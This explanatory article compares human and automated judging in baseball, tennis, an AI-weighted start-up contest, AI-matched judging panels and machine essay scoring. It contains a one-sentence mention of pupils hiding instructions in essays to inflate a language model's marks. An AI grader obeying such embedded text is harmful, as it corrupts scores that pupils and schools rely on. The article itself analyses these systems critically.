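The website Umpire Scorecards rated individual umpires as 91% to 96% accurate in 2025, which would mean 6 to 14 wrong calls in a game with 158 calls. Players on the field decide which calls to challenge, and at mid-April rates their challenges corrected about 2.2 per game. If umpires were no more accurate in 2026, challenges fixed roughly 15% to 35% of their mistakes.

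### How umpires changed their calls

Lee and colleagues also examined whether umpires call pitches differently when players can challenge them. They used 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to August 2026 and modelled the chance of a strike call near each edge of the zone as

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* + *α*)/*σ*)),

where *d* is how many inches inside the edge the pitch passed, *α* is how far outside the true edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and *σ* is how blurred that boundary is. An umpire who is strict but inconsistent has a low *α* and a high *σ*. If *α* is zero and *σ* is one inch, a pitch one inch inside the edge has a 73% chance of a strike call, and a pitch one inch outside has a 27% chance.

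In 2026 *α* fell by more than the trend since 2015 predicted, which means that umpires called a smaller zone. *σ* continued its earlier trend, so umpires had not become unusually good at seeing the boundary. Among standard fastballs within three inches of an edge, umpires called strikes on 42% of those that missed the zone between 2015 and 2025, but on only 25% in 2026. They wrongly called balls on 15% of those inside the zone in both periods. For changeups, a slower pitch, the share of pitches inside the zone that were wrongly called balls rose from 13% to 18%.

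The improvement is hard to attribute to the challenge system alone, because MLB introduced it together with a new strike zone. The study measured every season against that 2026 zone, which umpires in earlier seasons were not trying to enforce. Some evidence suggests that individual corrections affect later calls. After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires were more likely to call strikes at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game, but the researchers could no longer detect the change by the start of the umpires' next game. Corrections from strike to ball had a weaker effect, which could have been chance.

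The smaller zone probably explains much of the early rise in walks. By mid-April batters were walking in 9.9% of their turns, compared with the usual 8% to 9%. The extra walks must have come from pitches that nobody successfully challenged, because overturned calls should have made walks slightly rarer. Catchers had by then turned about 330 balls into strikes, while batters had turned only about 220 strikes into balls. Umpires were calling fewer strikes outside the zone, and batters were also swinging less often, perhaps because they had noticed. The system therefore seems to influence many more calls than the 1.4% it reverses, although nobody has measured how many.

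### Calls within the margin of error

Some reversals depend on distances smaller than the cameras can reliably measure. MLB puts the system's margin of error at about a sixth of an inch, according to Passan (2026), in *MLB 2026*. Of the first 175 challenges, a dozen involved pitches within that margin of the edge, and 42 were decided by less than half an inch.

League officials told The New York Times in 2025 that the median error was 0.17 inches, or about a sixth of an inch. Half of all measurements are off by more than that, so "margin of error" is too generous a term for this figure. The officials were 99% confident that an error would be below 0.48 inches. If errors are equally likely in every direction and follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.15 inches across any one edge. A ruling that a pitch missed by 0.1 inches would then be wrong about one time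 in four, and a ruling that it missed by 0.2 inches about one time in eleven. In the first week, Seattle's Randy Arozarena had a strikeout changed to a walk on a pitch ruled to have missed by 0.2 inches.

Cricket handles this problem by letting the umpire's decision stand when the ball-tracking result is marginal. Baseball could do the same, but it would probably get more calls wrong. At 0.1 inches from the edge, the formula above gives an unbiased umpire with the 2026 level of blur only about a 53% chance of being right, compared with about 75% for the cameras. The better objection is to the on-screen animation, which shows the ball narrowly missing but doesn't show the margin of error. One fan told Wang and colleagues that the system was "99% accurate" because of the graphic. MLB has published no official performance record that would confirm or refute that claim, but it could at least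 display the margin of error beside the distance.

### Tennis umpires before and after review

Tennis introduced challenges twenty years before baseball did, and its evidence is easier to interpret because the lines on the court stayed the same when challenges began. The Hawk-Eye camera system, which baseball now uses too, reconstructs where a ball landed with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, according to its maker. From March 2006, players could make two or three challenges per set, and they kept a challenge if it succeeded. Because Hawk-Eye had already recorded some tournaments before then, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, could check officials' first calls against the same cameras before and after review began.

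The researchers compared 109 men's singles matches without review and 589 with it, all from 2005 to 2009 and none on clay. Because the records gave only the final decision, they worked out the officials' original calls from ball positions and logs of challenges, and checked the results against match videos. They then compared balls that landed at similar distances from the line, allowing for speed, score, round and type of tournament.

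Once players could challenge calls, tennis officials called more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 millimetres in, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. This is likely because the two mistakes have different consequences. After a wrong "in" call, play continues unless a player challenges, in which case the camera system shows who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, and if the system reverses it, the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, then defend that decision to an annoyed player in front of the crowd.

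Total errors may not have changed. Within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a fall of about 8%, but the standard error was 0.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported the 8% fall from an earlier version of the study without that qualification. The evidence for a shift between kinds of error is stronger but not conclusive. Tournaments with and without review were mostly different events. When the researchers kept only those they had observed under both systems, the shift had the same direction and about 70% of the size but was no longer statistically significant. Their reading is also supported by changes within single matches, where officials became more likely to call close balls in after the system had just reversed one of their "out" calls.

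Whether this made tennis fairer depends partly on which mistakes players caught. They got 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls corrected. Officials had shifted towards wrong "in" calls, which players were better at catching. That helped, but about two thirds of those calls still stood.

### Wimbledon without line judges

Tennis has since gone much further. At the 2020 US Open, organisers removed line judges from all but two of the main courts, and the men's tour adopted electronic calling at all its events in 2025. Cameras track every ball and a recorded voice calls "out" at once. Players no longer appeal to the machine, because it makes the first call. Wimbledon also gave up line judges in 2025, after 147 years. The French Open, played on clay where the ball leaves a mark, still used them that year.

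On 6 July 2025 Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was playing Sonay Kartal of Britain on Wimbledon's Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, with Pavlyuchenkova one point from winning the game, Kartal hit a ball clearly beyond the baseline, but the automatic system did not call it out. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped the rally, telephoned for information, announced that the system had not tracked the ball and ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game. Pavlyuchenkova told Helwerth that the game had been stolen from her, but she won the match.

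The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, found that an operator had switched off tracking on part of the court by mistake. It stayed off for one game, and the system missed three balls that landed out. Helwerth called two of them himself without knowing that anything was wrong. The rules allowed him to call the third as well, because the chair umpire makes the call when the electronic system fails, and the players replay the point only if the umpire cannot tell where the ball landed. Nobody else could have corrected the missed call, because the players had no challenges and the tournament had no video review. The operators had not told Helwerth that the system was off. Pavlyuchenkova said afterwards that he told her he had seen the ball land out. If so, he had the authority and the knowledge to give her the game, but relied on a system that was not tracking that part of the court. This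 looks like a form of automation bias, although an umpire who hears no call on a ball he thought was out has some reason to doubt what he saw.

The club apologised to both players and changed the software so that operators could no longer switch tracking off by hand. This addressed the cause of that failure but did not settle what an umpire should do if the system failed again. Two days later, in a quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, the system called a fault in the middle of a rally, on a forehand that had landed well in. It had not registered the start of the point because a ball boy was still crossing the court when Fritz began his serve. The umpire again ordered a replay.

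### Why baseball kept the umpire's first call

MLB could have followed tennis to full automation. It tested this in the minor leagues, where the system called every pitch and the umpire heard the result through an earpiece. South Korea's top league has used automatic calls on every pitch since 2024. MLB stopped at challenges mainly because people in the sport wanted it to. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%. This is a good reason for a league that sells entertainment, but such preferences may not last. Tennis players and spectators had challenges for more than a decade before most tournaments dropped them, and the baseball survey came before anyone had watched a full major-league season with the system.

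Defenders of the challenge format also want to protect the catcher's skill of "framing", which means receiving a borderline pitch so smoothly that the umpire takes it for a strike. Full automation would make framing worthless. This argument applies only to baseball, because a tennis player cannot change where a ball appears to land, and how convincing it is depends on whether one admires catchers for misleading umpires. Deciding when to challenge is a newer skill, and the economist Daniel Martin, one of Almog's co-authors, thinks spectators enjoy even seeing a machine overrule an umpire. Tennis had both of these attractions and gave them up when it moved to fully automatic calls.

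Rob Manfred, baseball's commissioner, says the league never promised to get everything right and wants players to be able to revisit a call in an important situation. But the challenge system helps only when a player notices the mistake. Marte's strikeout was the kind of call Manfred has in mind, and it stood. Before electronic calling, tennis had the same weakness because players left most wrong calls uncorrected.

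The strike zone is harder to define than a painted line. This was a strong argument for caution while MLB was still testing different zones, but it is much weaker now. The league already trusts one fixed zone to settle full counts with the bases loaded, so it cannot easily argue that the same zone is too uncertain for an ordinary first pitch.

Money may explain more of the difference than the people who run either sport admit. A tennis match could need nine line judges as well as the chair umpire, and automation replaced 190 to 200 line judges at the US Open. Baseball would still need a plate umpire for other calls, so fully automating balls and strikes would save little in wages. Baseball also earns revenue from challenges, because a telephone company sponsors each one.

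The events at Wimbledon suggest a better reason than most of these. If the cameras fail in a baseball game, players lose the right to appeal, but the umpire has been calling every pitch all season and simply continues. When they fail in a tennis match, the umpire must suddenly make a call that the machine normally makes, perhaps without knowing that it has stopped. Tennis could reduce that risk without bringing back line judges by alerting the umpire as soon as tracking stops and having umpires practise calling lines without it.

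## A start-up contest that gave AI a share of the score

In *Enhancing Selection of Climate Tech Startups with AI* (2025), Turliuk, Sevilla and colleagues describe a contest that gave an AI system a fixed share of the decision about which of 57 young companies was best. They also published the scores, so anyone can recalculate the results and see how much the AI changed them.

### Three rounds and three weights

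The ClimaTech Great Global Innovation Challenge used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to read the answers on each application form. The AI scored every start-up from 1 to 5 on climate impact, creativity, feasibility and team. The organisers kept 36 entries and removed the other 21. Eleven human judges then scored the 36 from their slide decks, usually three judges to a start-up, without seeing the AI's scores. The semi-final total was

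total = 0.75 × average human score + 0.25 × AI score.

Under these weights, the AI's score counted as much as that of each of three human judges. The organisers used the totals to choose two early-stage and two late-stage finalists, including at least one from the global south. Five people and one AI judge scored the final.

| Round | Entries | Human weight | AI weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | 57 reduced to 36 | 0% | 100% |
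| Semi-final | 36 reduced to 4 | 75% | 25% |
| Final | 4 | 83.3% | 16.7% |

In the final, the AI had even less influence than its weight suggests. The human judges agreed beforehand that if the six votes split three to three, the side with three people would win, so the AI could never change the result of a vote between two start-ups. The four finalists, which the paper calls E, G, A and B, finished in the same order as they would have on human scores alone. The AI's weight would have had to exceed about 34% to swap second and third place.

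The AI judge was also inconsistent. Given the same input, one part of the system scored B above A, while another part, which joined the judges' discussion, favored A.

### The entries that no person read

Only the AI scored the 21 start-ups it removed, which were 37% of the field. Advertising a 75% human weight can easily hide this, because that weight applies only to entries that survive the first cut.

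The cut-off fell within a group of fifteen start-ups that had identical AI marks on all four criteria, for a total of 3.7. Six of them advanced and nine were eliminated, and Turliuk and colleagues don't explain how the organisers chose. The human judges later ranked the six between 17th and 36th out of 36, which suggests that the other nine probably wouldn't have won. But six is a small sample. If one in five such start-ups would make the judges' top ten, a group of six would still include none of them about a quarter of the time.

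The organisers wanted two or three judges per start-up and no more than nine start-ups per judge. The judges produced 98 sets of scores, enough for all 57 entries to have one judge and 41 of them to have a second. By letting the AI cut entries first, the organisers chose to have fewer entries read by more judges each. They could also have added a few rejected entries at random to the judges' batches to see whether people rated any of them highly.

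The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds medical research, keeps people involved at this stage. According to *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024), the system recommends removing a proposal only if all three language models place it in the bottom class. Two experts then check it, and either can send it on to full review. In 2023 the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the experts sent 35 of those on to full review. Only one of the 35 reached the interview stage, and it didn't win funding.

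The foundation had first run the models in secret alongside its normal process. They flagged 116 of 546 proposals, including one that two experts reviewed and agreed to remove but that the normal process went on to fund. This is some reason to doubt that a human check is enough, especially since Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found that AI advice swayed screeners most when it favoured rejection. The foundation discovered the mistake only because every proposal also went through the normal process, whereas ClimaTech's organisers had nothing to compare their cut with.

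### How far the rankings agreed

The human and AI rankings of the 36 semi-finalists agreed moderately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

The disagreements are hard to interpret because the AI read the application forms, the judges read the slide decks, and neither saw the other's material. Start-up AB, for example, was in the AI's top ten and the judges' bottom five. Its form included key information that was missing from its deck, such as who was on the team. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of another start-up competition, avoided this problem by giving the AI the same business plans and rubric that the judges had used.

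The correlation also leaves out the 21 entries that the AI scored lowest. If people would also have given them low scores, agreement across the whole field would have been higher than 0.47. The AI's scores were also coarse, with 15 of the 36 start-ups getting exactly 4.0.

### Why equal weights need not mean equal influence

A score influences a ranking only as far as it varies. Let *s*_H and *s*_A be the standard deviations of the human and AI scores, which measure how widely each set spreads around its average. Let *r* be the correlation between the two sets, and *w*_H and *w*_A their nominal weights. The variance of the total, the square of its standard deviation, is

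*w*_H²*s*_H² + *w*_A²*s*_A² + 2*w*_H*w*_A*r* *s*_H*s*_A.

Suppose a contest weights AI and human scores 50:50, the two are uncorrelated, and the standard deviation is 3 for the AI scores and 1 for the human scores. The human scores contribute 0.5² × 1² = 0.25 to the variance of the total, and the AI scores contribute 0.5² × 3² = 2.25. The AI scores therefore account for 90% of the variance, even though both have equal weight.

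Standardising the scores fixes this. The organisers subtract each judge's average from that judge's scores and divide the result by that judge's standard deviation. Both sets of scores then have a standard deviation of 1, and each contributes half.

With three or more components, standardising may not be enough. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to standardised scores for publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration have a 0.7 correlation and neither is related to publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them but only 0.23 for publications. Similarly, two judges with similar tastes can outweigh a third. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, give a formula that removes this effect. The formula suits a dean who wants three different qualities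 to count equally, but seems risky for a panel of judges, who may agree because they are right.

ClimaTech's AI scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, against 0.6 for the human scores. If the shared term in the formula is split equally, the AI accounted for only about 12% of the variance in the semi-final totals, half its nominal weight. But it probably changed three of the four finalists. Leaving aside the rule about the global south, the human averages alone would have sent A, F, H and I through, while the combined totals sent A, B, E and G. The leading start-ups were so close that small differences in the AI scores could change who went through, and G beat H by 0.05 points. G ranked 16th on the human judges' standardised scores and joint first with the AI. Some essay tests send disagreements like this to another marker, but ClimaTech averaged them.

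The organisers calculated totals from both raw and standardised scores and allowed themselves to use either. On the standardised totals, K would have taken the second early-stage place instead of B. Organisers should make this kind of choice before anyone sees the scores.

Standardising assumes that a judge with a low average is harsh and hasn't just drawn weak entries. E and G both averaged 3.9 from their human judges, but E ranked 2nd after standardising and G 16th, because E's judges gave lower marks overall. The AI scored every entry, and its averages for the two batches were almost the same (4.19 for E's and 4.24 for G's), which suggests that E's judges were harsher. Comparing batches in this way may be a better use of the AI than giving it a quarter of the score.

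A human recording error may also have affected the final. One judge's scores list C twice, at 3.4 and 4.7, and omit O, which the other judges of that batch scored. C's average includes both scores. If the 3.4 was meant for O, C's total should have been 4.45, ahead of B's 4.28.

### The weight that minimises error

If accuracy is the goal, there is a formula for the best weight. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, Bates and Granger worked it out in 1969 for pairs of forecasts. Suppose each entry has a true score *t*. The human score is *t* + *e*_H and the AI score is *t* + *e*_A, where *e*_H and *e*_A are errors that average zero. Let σ_H and σ_A be the standard deviations of these errors, and ρ the correlation between them. If the human score has weight *w*_H and the AI score has weight 1 − *w*_H, the variance of the combined error is

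*V* = *w*_H²σ_H² + (1 − *w*_H)²σ_A² + 2*w*_H(1 − *w*_H)ρσ_Hσ_A.

*V* is smallest where its slope with respect to *w*_H is zero:

2*w*_Hσ_H² − 2(1 − *w*_H)σ_A² + 2(1 − 2*w*_H)ρσ_Hσ_A = 0.

Solving for *w*_H gives

*w*_H = (σ_A² − ρσ_Hσ_A) / (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A).

If a human judge has σ_H = 2, an AI has σ_A = 1, and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), the human weight is 20%. The combined score then has a typical error of 0.89, which beats the AI's 1.00 even though the human is much less accurate. A 50:50 split would give 1.12, so a badly weighted pair can do worse than its better member alone, as some experiments with human and AI teams have also found.

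If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the human weight falls to zero. Above 0.5 it becomes negative, so the best estimate moves away from the human score. In general, the less accurate judge should get positive weight only if ρ is smaller than the better judge's error divided by the worse judge's. A human judge who makes different mistakes from the machine can therefore be more useful than a somewhat more accurate one who makes the same mistakes.

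By the same formula, ClimaTech's 75:25 split between human judges and AI is ideal if the AI is exactly as accurate as each of the three human judges and all four make independent errors. Averaging the three human scores then cuts their error variance to a third of one judge's. If the human judges' errors instead had a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the AI's, the best human weight would be 60%.

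### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that a true score exists. For start-ups, later profits or emissions savings might serve as one, but Turliuk and colleagues had no long-term results. Stanford Impact Labs, in *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, used its own past funding decisions instead. Across more than 200 applications, its AI system matched generalist reviewers at picking the proposals that the funder eventually supported. But those reviewers had helped decide which proposals advanced, so the AI would get no credit for picking a good proposal they had rejected. Stanford Impact Labs acknowledges that no objective benchmark exists for the right shortlist, and people there still review every proposal.

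For creativity or artistry, there may be no true score beyond what competent judges think, and their opinions change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, collected 7,938 ratings of research ideas from 63 scientists in two waves and found that the scientists' judgments shifted from one wave to the next. Without a true score, σ_H and σ_A have no meaning. The organisers can still measure disagreement, but choosing the weight means deciding whose judgment should count.

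Both judges must also be estimating the same true score, but ClimaTech's definition of the best start-up changed slightly between rounds. The semi-final scores add up only if climate impact counted for 30% and team for 20%. The scores in the final match the published rubric, which gives climate impact 20% and team 30%.

A bias that affects every entry equally doesn't change a ranking. The AI gave the semi-finalists 4.1 on average and the judges gave them 3.4, but adding 0.7 to every score wouldn't change anyone's place. A bias towards one group can change the ranking. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), a small comparison of research proposals, GPT-4.1 scored proposals written with AI help 0.35 points higher for broad applicability than those that people wrote together. A human panel scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.16 points lower than the others. The panel may have been the biased one, but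 they can't both be right. If an AI overrated such entries by 0.4 points, a 25% weight would add 0.1 to their totals, twice the margin by which G beat H.

Choosing the best weight also requires knowing how large each judge's errors are, and disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal this. If the errors are independent, a human error of 2 and an AI error of 1 produce as much disagreement as a human error of 1 and an AI error of 2, but the best human weight is 20% in the first case and 80% in the second. The spread of the scores can also mislead. The AI gave so many start-ups the same mark that it would have looked accurate if ClimaTech's organisers had assumed that each judge's errors were unrelated to the true scores. Using that assumption with the spreads and correlation above, they would have given people a weight of only about 16%.

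Organisers can at least run an AI judge twice to check whether its scores are consistent, though this doesn't show whether they are correct. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports such a test of AI referees that set the difficulty of each of 378 moves in a strategy exercise. With the dice rolls kept the same, a second run changed 14% to 16% of outcomes when the referee chose the difficulty freely, and 3% to 6% when it started from a number in the rulebook.

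Even forecasters, who eventually learn the true answer, struggle to estimate good weights for combining forecasts. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes a repeated finding that simple averages beat more sophisticated combinations in practice. With 36 entries and no later results, ClimaTech had much less evidence for setting weights, so giving each judge an equal share was a reasonable starting point.

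Finally, the formula considers only accuracy, and it counts an error about the 30th-best start-up as heavily as one about the fourth-best. A contest with four places in the final mostly needs to be right about the top entries. *Forecast combinations* notes that the best weights can change a great deal when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. Wrongly removing a future winner may well do more harm than giving a weak entry one more reading, which is a reason to let more entries through the first cut.

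Entrants who lose also care how they were judged. ClimaTech's organisers published the AI's instructions in advance, which was fair to entrants but also let them tailor their entries to those instructions. The organisers made the AI judge look and sound like Tod Hynes, one of the paper's authors. Entrants thanked "AI Tod" for its questions, but some people found it creepy, and opinions of its fairness were divided. σ_A does not measure any of these effects.

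### Choosing the judges instead of the winners

AI can influence a contest without scoring anything. The Harvard President's Innovation Challenge awards more than $500,000 a year to start-ups founded by students and alumni. In 2025, an algorithm matched its 231 judges with 101 semi-finalists. Xi, Pi and colleagues built the algorithm, and their paper *Who is a Better Matchmaker?* (2025) compares its choices with those of a human organiser.

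The algorithm first estimates how well each judge's profile fits each application by comparing their distinctive words and overall meaning. It combines five language-processing methods, using the weights that best reproduced the scores researchers and contest staff gave to 105 matches. This is the same weighting problem as before, with expert opinion in place of the true score. A second program then assigns 12 judges to each start-up. It tries to make the worst-matched start-up's panel as good as possible while avoiding conflicts of interest and giving no judge more than seven start-ups.

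For the experiment, the organiser and the algorithm separately assigned judges to the 19 start-ups in the smallest of three tracks. The judges didn't know who or what had chosen them. They rated how well each start-up fitted their expertise on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 309 ratings. The algorithm's matches averaged 3.90 and the organiser's 3.94, a difference that could easily be chance. Matches that both chose averaged 4.10. Matching took the organiser 8 to 12 hours, while the algorithm needed one or two hours of mostly automated data collection and a couple of minutes to run.

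The algorithm therefore seems to be about as good as the organiser at finding judges who feel qualified. A small difference could still exist, and judges who feel qualified don't necessarily judge well. In the other two tracks, the organisers adjusted the algorithm's matches by hand before using them. The study didn't test whether those adjustments helped.

The choice of judges matters because judges mark differently. In ClimaTech's semi-final, judges' average marks ranged from 2.8 to 3.9, and three people gave start-up AA scores of 4.4, 2.7 and 1.6. Replacing the harshest judge with the most generous one would typically raise a start-up's average by 0.37 points on a panel of three, but by only 0.09 on Harvard's panels of 12. The algorithm has no formal weight in the result, but it could affect the result considerably on a small panel. Xi and colleagues warn that entrants could reword their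 applications to attract favourable judges.

Each of the 19 start-ups had judges from both sources, so Harvard could use the same experiment to estimate the algorithm's effect on results. The study compared how well the judges thought they fitted the start-ups. Comparing the scores they gave would show whether the algorithm's panels would have picked different winners.

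## Essay tests in the United States: sharing the marking

Unlike ClimaTech, some American testing bodies send an essay to another person when the human and machine scores differ too much. On the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, a person reads every essay. In Texas's state school tests, software alone marks about seven in ten written answers, a practice England's exams regulator does not allow.

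### Building an essay scorer

An automated scorer usually starts from essays that people have already marked. Texas collected 3,000 answers in a trial and had people mark them in two rounds, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Cambium Assessment, which supplies the scoring engine, converts each answer into numbers that describe its spelling, grammar, paragraphing, sentence variety and meaning. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the human marks from these numbers. Cambium uses 70% of the marked answers to fit its models, 15% to combine them and 15% to test the engine, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests.

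A Texas marker gives an essay up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions, such as spelling and grammar. The state adds two markers' points together, so the maximum is 10. The engine copies this arrangement, with one model predicting the first marker's points and another the second's. Suppose the first model gives probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% to a conventions mark of 0, 1 or 2, and the second gives 10%, 60% and 30%. The chance that the two marks add up to 2 is

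0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39.

The most likely total is 3, with a 33% chance, so the pupil gets 2 out of 4 by a narrow margin.

Such an engine needs human-marked answers to each new question. A language model such as GPT-4o can mark without them if the examiner gives it written marking instructions, as ClimaTech did with its application forms. This is cheaper to set up, but the examiner still needs human-marked essays to check the model's marks, and the same essay may get a different mark on a second run. Pupils can also sometimes raise a language model's mark by hiding an instruction in the essay, which would not work on an engine that only measures features of the text. Developers can combine the two approaches by training a language model on marked essays.

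Texas officials insist, correctly, that their engine is not AI "such as ChatGPT". But it is still machine learning, because the developers train it on marked examples, as Walter Stroup, a professor of education, told The Austin Chronicle for *Making the Grade* (2026).

### When the machine's score counts

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, at first used its e-rater engine only to check human scores. Under the rule ETS introduced in 2008, as described by the test-preparation company PowerScore, the human score stood if it differed from e-rater's by less than half a point on a six-point scale. Otherwise a second person marked the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) call this a check-score model. E-rater's score doesn't count towards the final score, but it can change the result by triggering a second human marking. If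 a person gives 4, e-rater gives 3 and the second person also gives 3, the candidate gets 3.5 instead of 4.

In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (2017), ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman argued for counting the machine's score. According to PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, ETS averages the human and machine scores if they "closely agree". Otherwise, a second person scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. The machine's score therefore has a nominal weight of 50%, but only when it is close to the person's. If "closely" meant within half a point, averaging could move the essay's score by no more than a quarter of a point from the person's.

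ETS has gone further with the TOEFL, its test of English as a foreign language. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* states that an AI engine will score the writing and speaking in the format introduced in January 2026, and that human ratings remain critical because they train the engine. People review "a sample of the machine-scored responses", according to another ETS document quoted on the blog TOEFL Resources. The blog notes that a person and a machine previously both scored every response.

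In Texas, the engine marks every English-language answer first, and at least 25% then go to people, whose mark replaces the engine's. People mark all the Spanish-language tests. In spring 2024, people marked 29% of the 3.2 million essays, which reached them in three ways:

- Cambium chose 9.0% at random to monitor the engine.
- The engine flagged 3.7% for unusual text or unusual scores.
- A further 16.5% had low confidence values, which estimate how likely the engine's mark is to match a human one.

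The human markers do not see the engine's score, so they cannot simply approve it.

The confidence threshold is relative, so each version of the engine sends human markers the 10% of answers it scored with the least confidence. Cambium ran two versions in 2024, one fitted to earlier trials and one refitted to that spring's answers. The threshold limits the cost of human marking better than it protects accuracy, because a much worse engine would still send only 10%. Any general decline has to be detected through the random sample. The state told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all affected answers if the engine stops matching human marks.

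Massachusetts uses human markers more in grade 10 than in grades 3 to 8. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, an automated scoring engine gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and people mark 10% of essays as a check. In grade 10, every essay gets one machine score and one human score.

| Test | Whose score counts | When a person marks the essay | Human readings per 100 essays |
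|---|---|---|---|
| GRE, check-score rule | The human's | Always; a second person if the scores differ by half a point or more | 100 to 200 |
| GRE, averaging rule | Human and machine averaged, or two humans averaged | Always; a second person if the scores do not closely agree | 100 to 200 |
| TOEFL from 2026 | The machine's | When ETS includes it in a sample | Depends on the sample |
| Texas, spring 2024 | The human's if there is one, otherwise the machine's | Random choice, unusual text or low confidence | About 55 |
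| Massachusetts, grades 3–8 | The machine's first score | 10% check, or if the engine cannot score it | About 10 |
| Massachusetts, grade 10 | Both | Always | At least 100 |

The Texas figure is higher than 29 because two people read most of the essays that go to human markers.

### Agreement and what it leaves out

Testing bodies usually measure agreement between human and machine marks with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which counts a two-point disagreement as four times as serious as a one-point disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 2, for example, giving the same essay a 0 and a 2 counts four times as heavily as giving it a 0 and a 1.

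| | Machine gives 0 | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives 0 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Person gives 1 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 40 |
| Person gives 2 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The formula is

κ = 1 − [Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*_ij] / [Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*_ij],

where *O*_ij is the number of essays to which the person gave *i* and the machine *j*. *E*_ij is the number to expect if the two sets of marks were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by 100. In the table, 32 essays differ by one point and 4 by two, so the top sum is 32 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 48. Unrelated marks would differ by one point on 48 essays and by two on 18, which gives 48 × 1 + 18 × 4 = 120. Kappa is therefore 1 − 48/120 = 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

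Kappa can rise while exact agreement falls. If the totals stayed the same but 60 essays matched and the other 40 differed by only one point, exact agreement would drop from 64% to 60% and kappa would rise to 0.67.

For essays, Texas requires a kappa of at least 0.70 and an engine average within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. On the random sample in 2024, kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, but the engine and the human markers gave the same total for ideas, out of 6, on only 49% to 59% of essays. Human markers also disagreed often, with two of them giving the same mark for ideas, out of 3, on 60% to 69% of essays. For every essay question, one of Cambium's two models matched a human marker more often than another human did.

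None of this proves that the engine measures writing skill. Suppose human marks have a correlation of 0.6 with skill and 0.8 with length, and skill and length are unrelated. The scores of a machine that only counted words would then correlate 0.8 with the human marks and zero with skill. Real markers are surely better than this, but a testing body could not tell from a higher kappa how much better, or whether the engine underrated one group of writers.

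Evidence of validity has to come from something other than the marks the engine imitates. Barkaoui and Woodworth compared e-rater scores with people's ratings of separate features in 192 essays by 48 learners of English. Some features tracked the score more closely on some types of task than on others, and the links tended to be stronger in essays written after a period of study. The same e-rater score may therefore reflect somewhat different qualities in different essays.

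### How 1,400 wrong scores got past the checks

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores did not fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, marked the essays again. She found that one score was off by one point and another by two, and she gave six out of seven to a third essay that had scored zero, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

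The state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the state rechecked the spread of scores in random batches. The problem was fixed by early August, before most families would have received full reports. It had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. State officials said this meant one or two pupils per affected district, but their figures work out at nearly ten essays per district. They described the cause only as a temporary "technical issue".

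If the 10% human check was random, the 75,000 essays checked should have included about 140 of the faulty ones. If people and the engine normally gave the same mark on 60% of essays, 140 bad marks would have lowered that rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and anyone watching the average would have missed it. An alert for every large gap, such as a zero from the engine and a six from a person, would probably have caught the fault. But the scores may instead have gone wrong after the human check, for example when one computer system passed them to another, in which case more human marking would not have helped.

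Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% of essays may not be enough. Checking 20% would have doubled the number of wrongly scored essays that people read, but would have made little difference if the state still looked only at averages. The early release of results to schools was the check that worked, and the state describes it as one of its ways of finding errors. But the examples of discrepancies that Cognia (2025) gave schools were administrative, such as wrong identification numbers and absences, while the teacher found the problem by comparing the scores with the essays.

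### Nonsense essays

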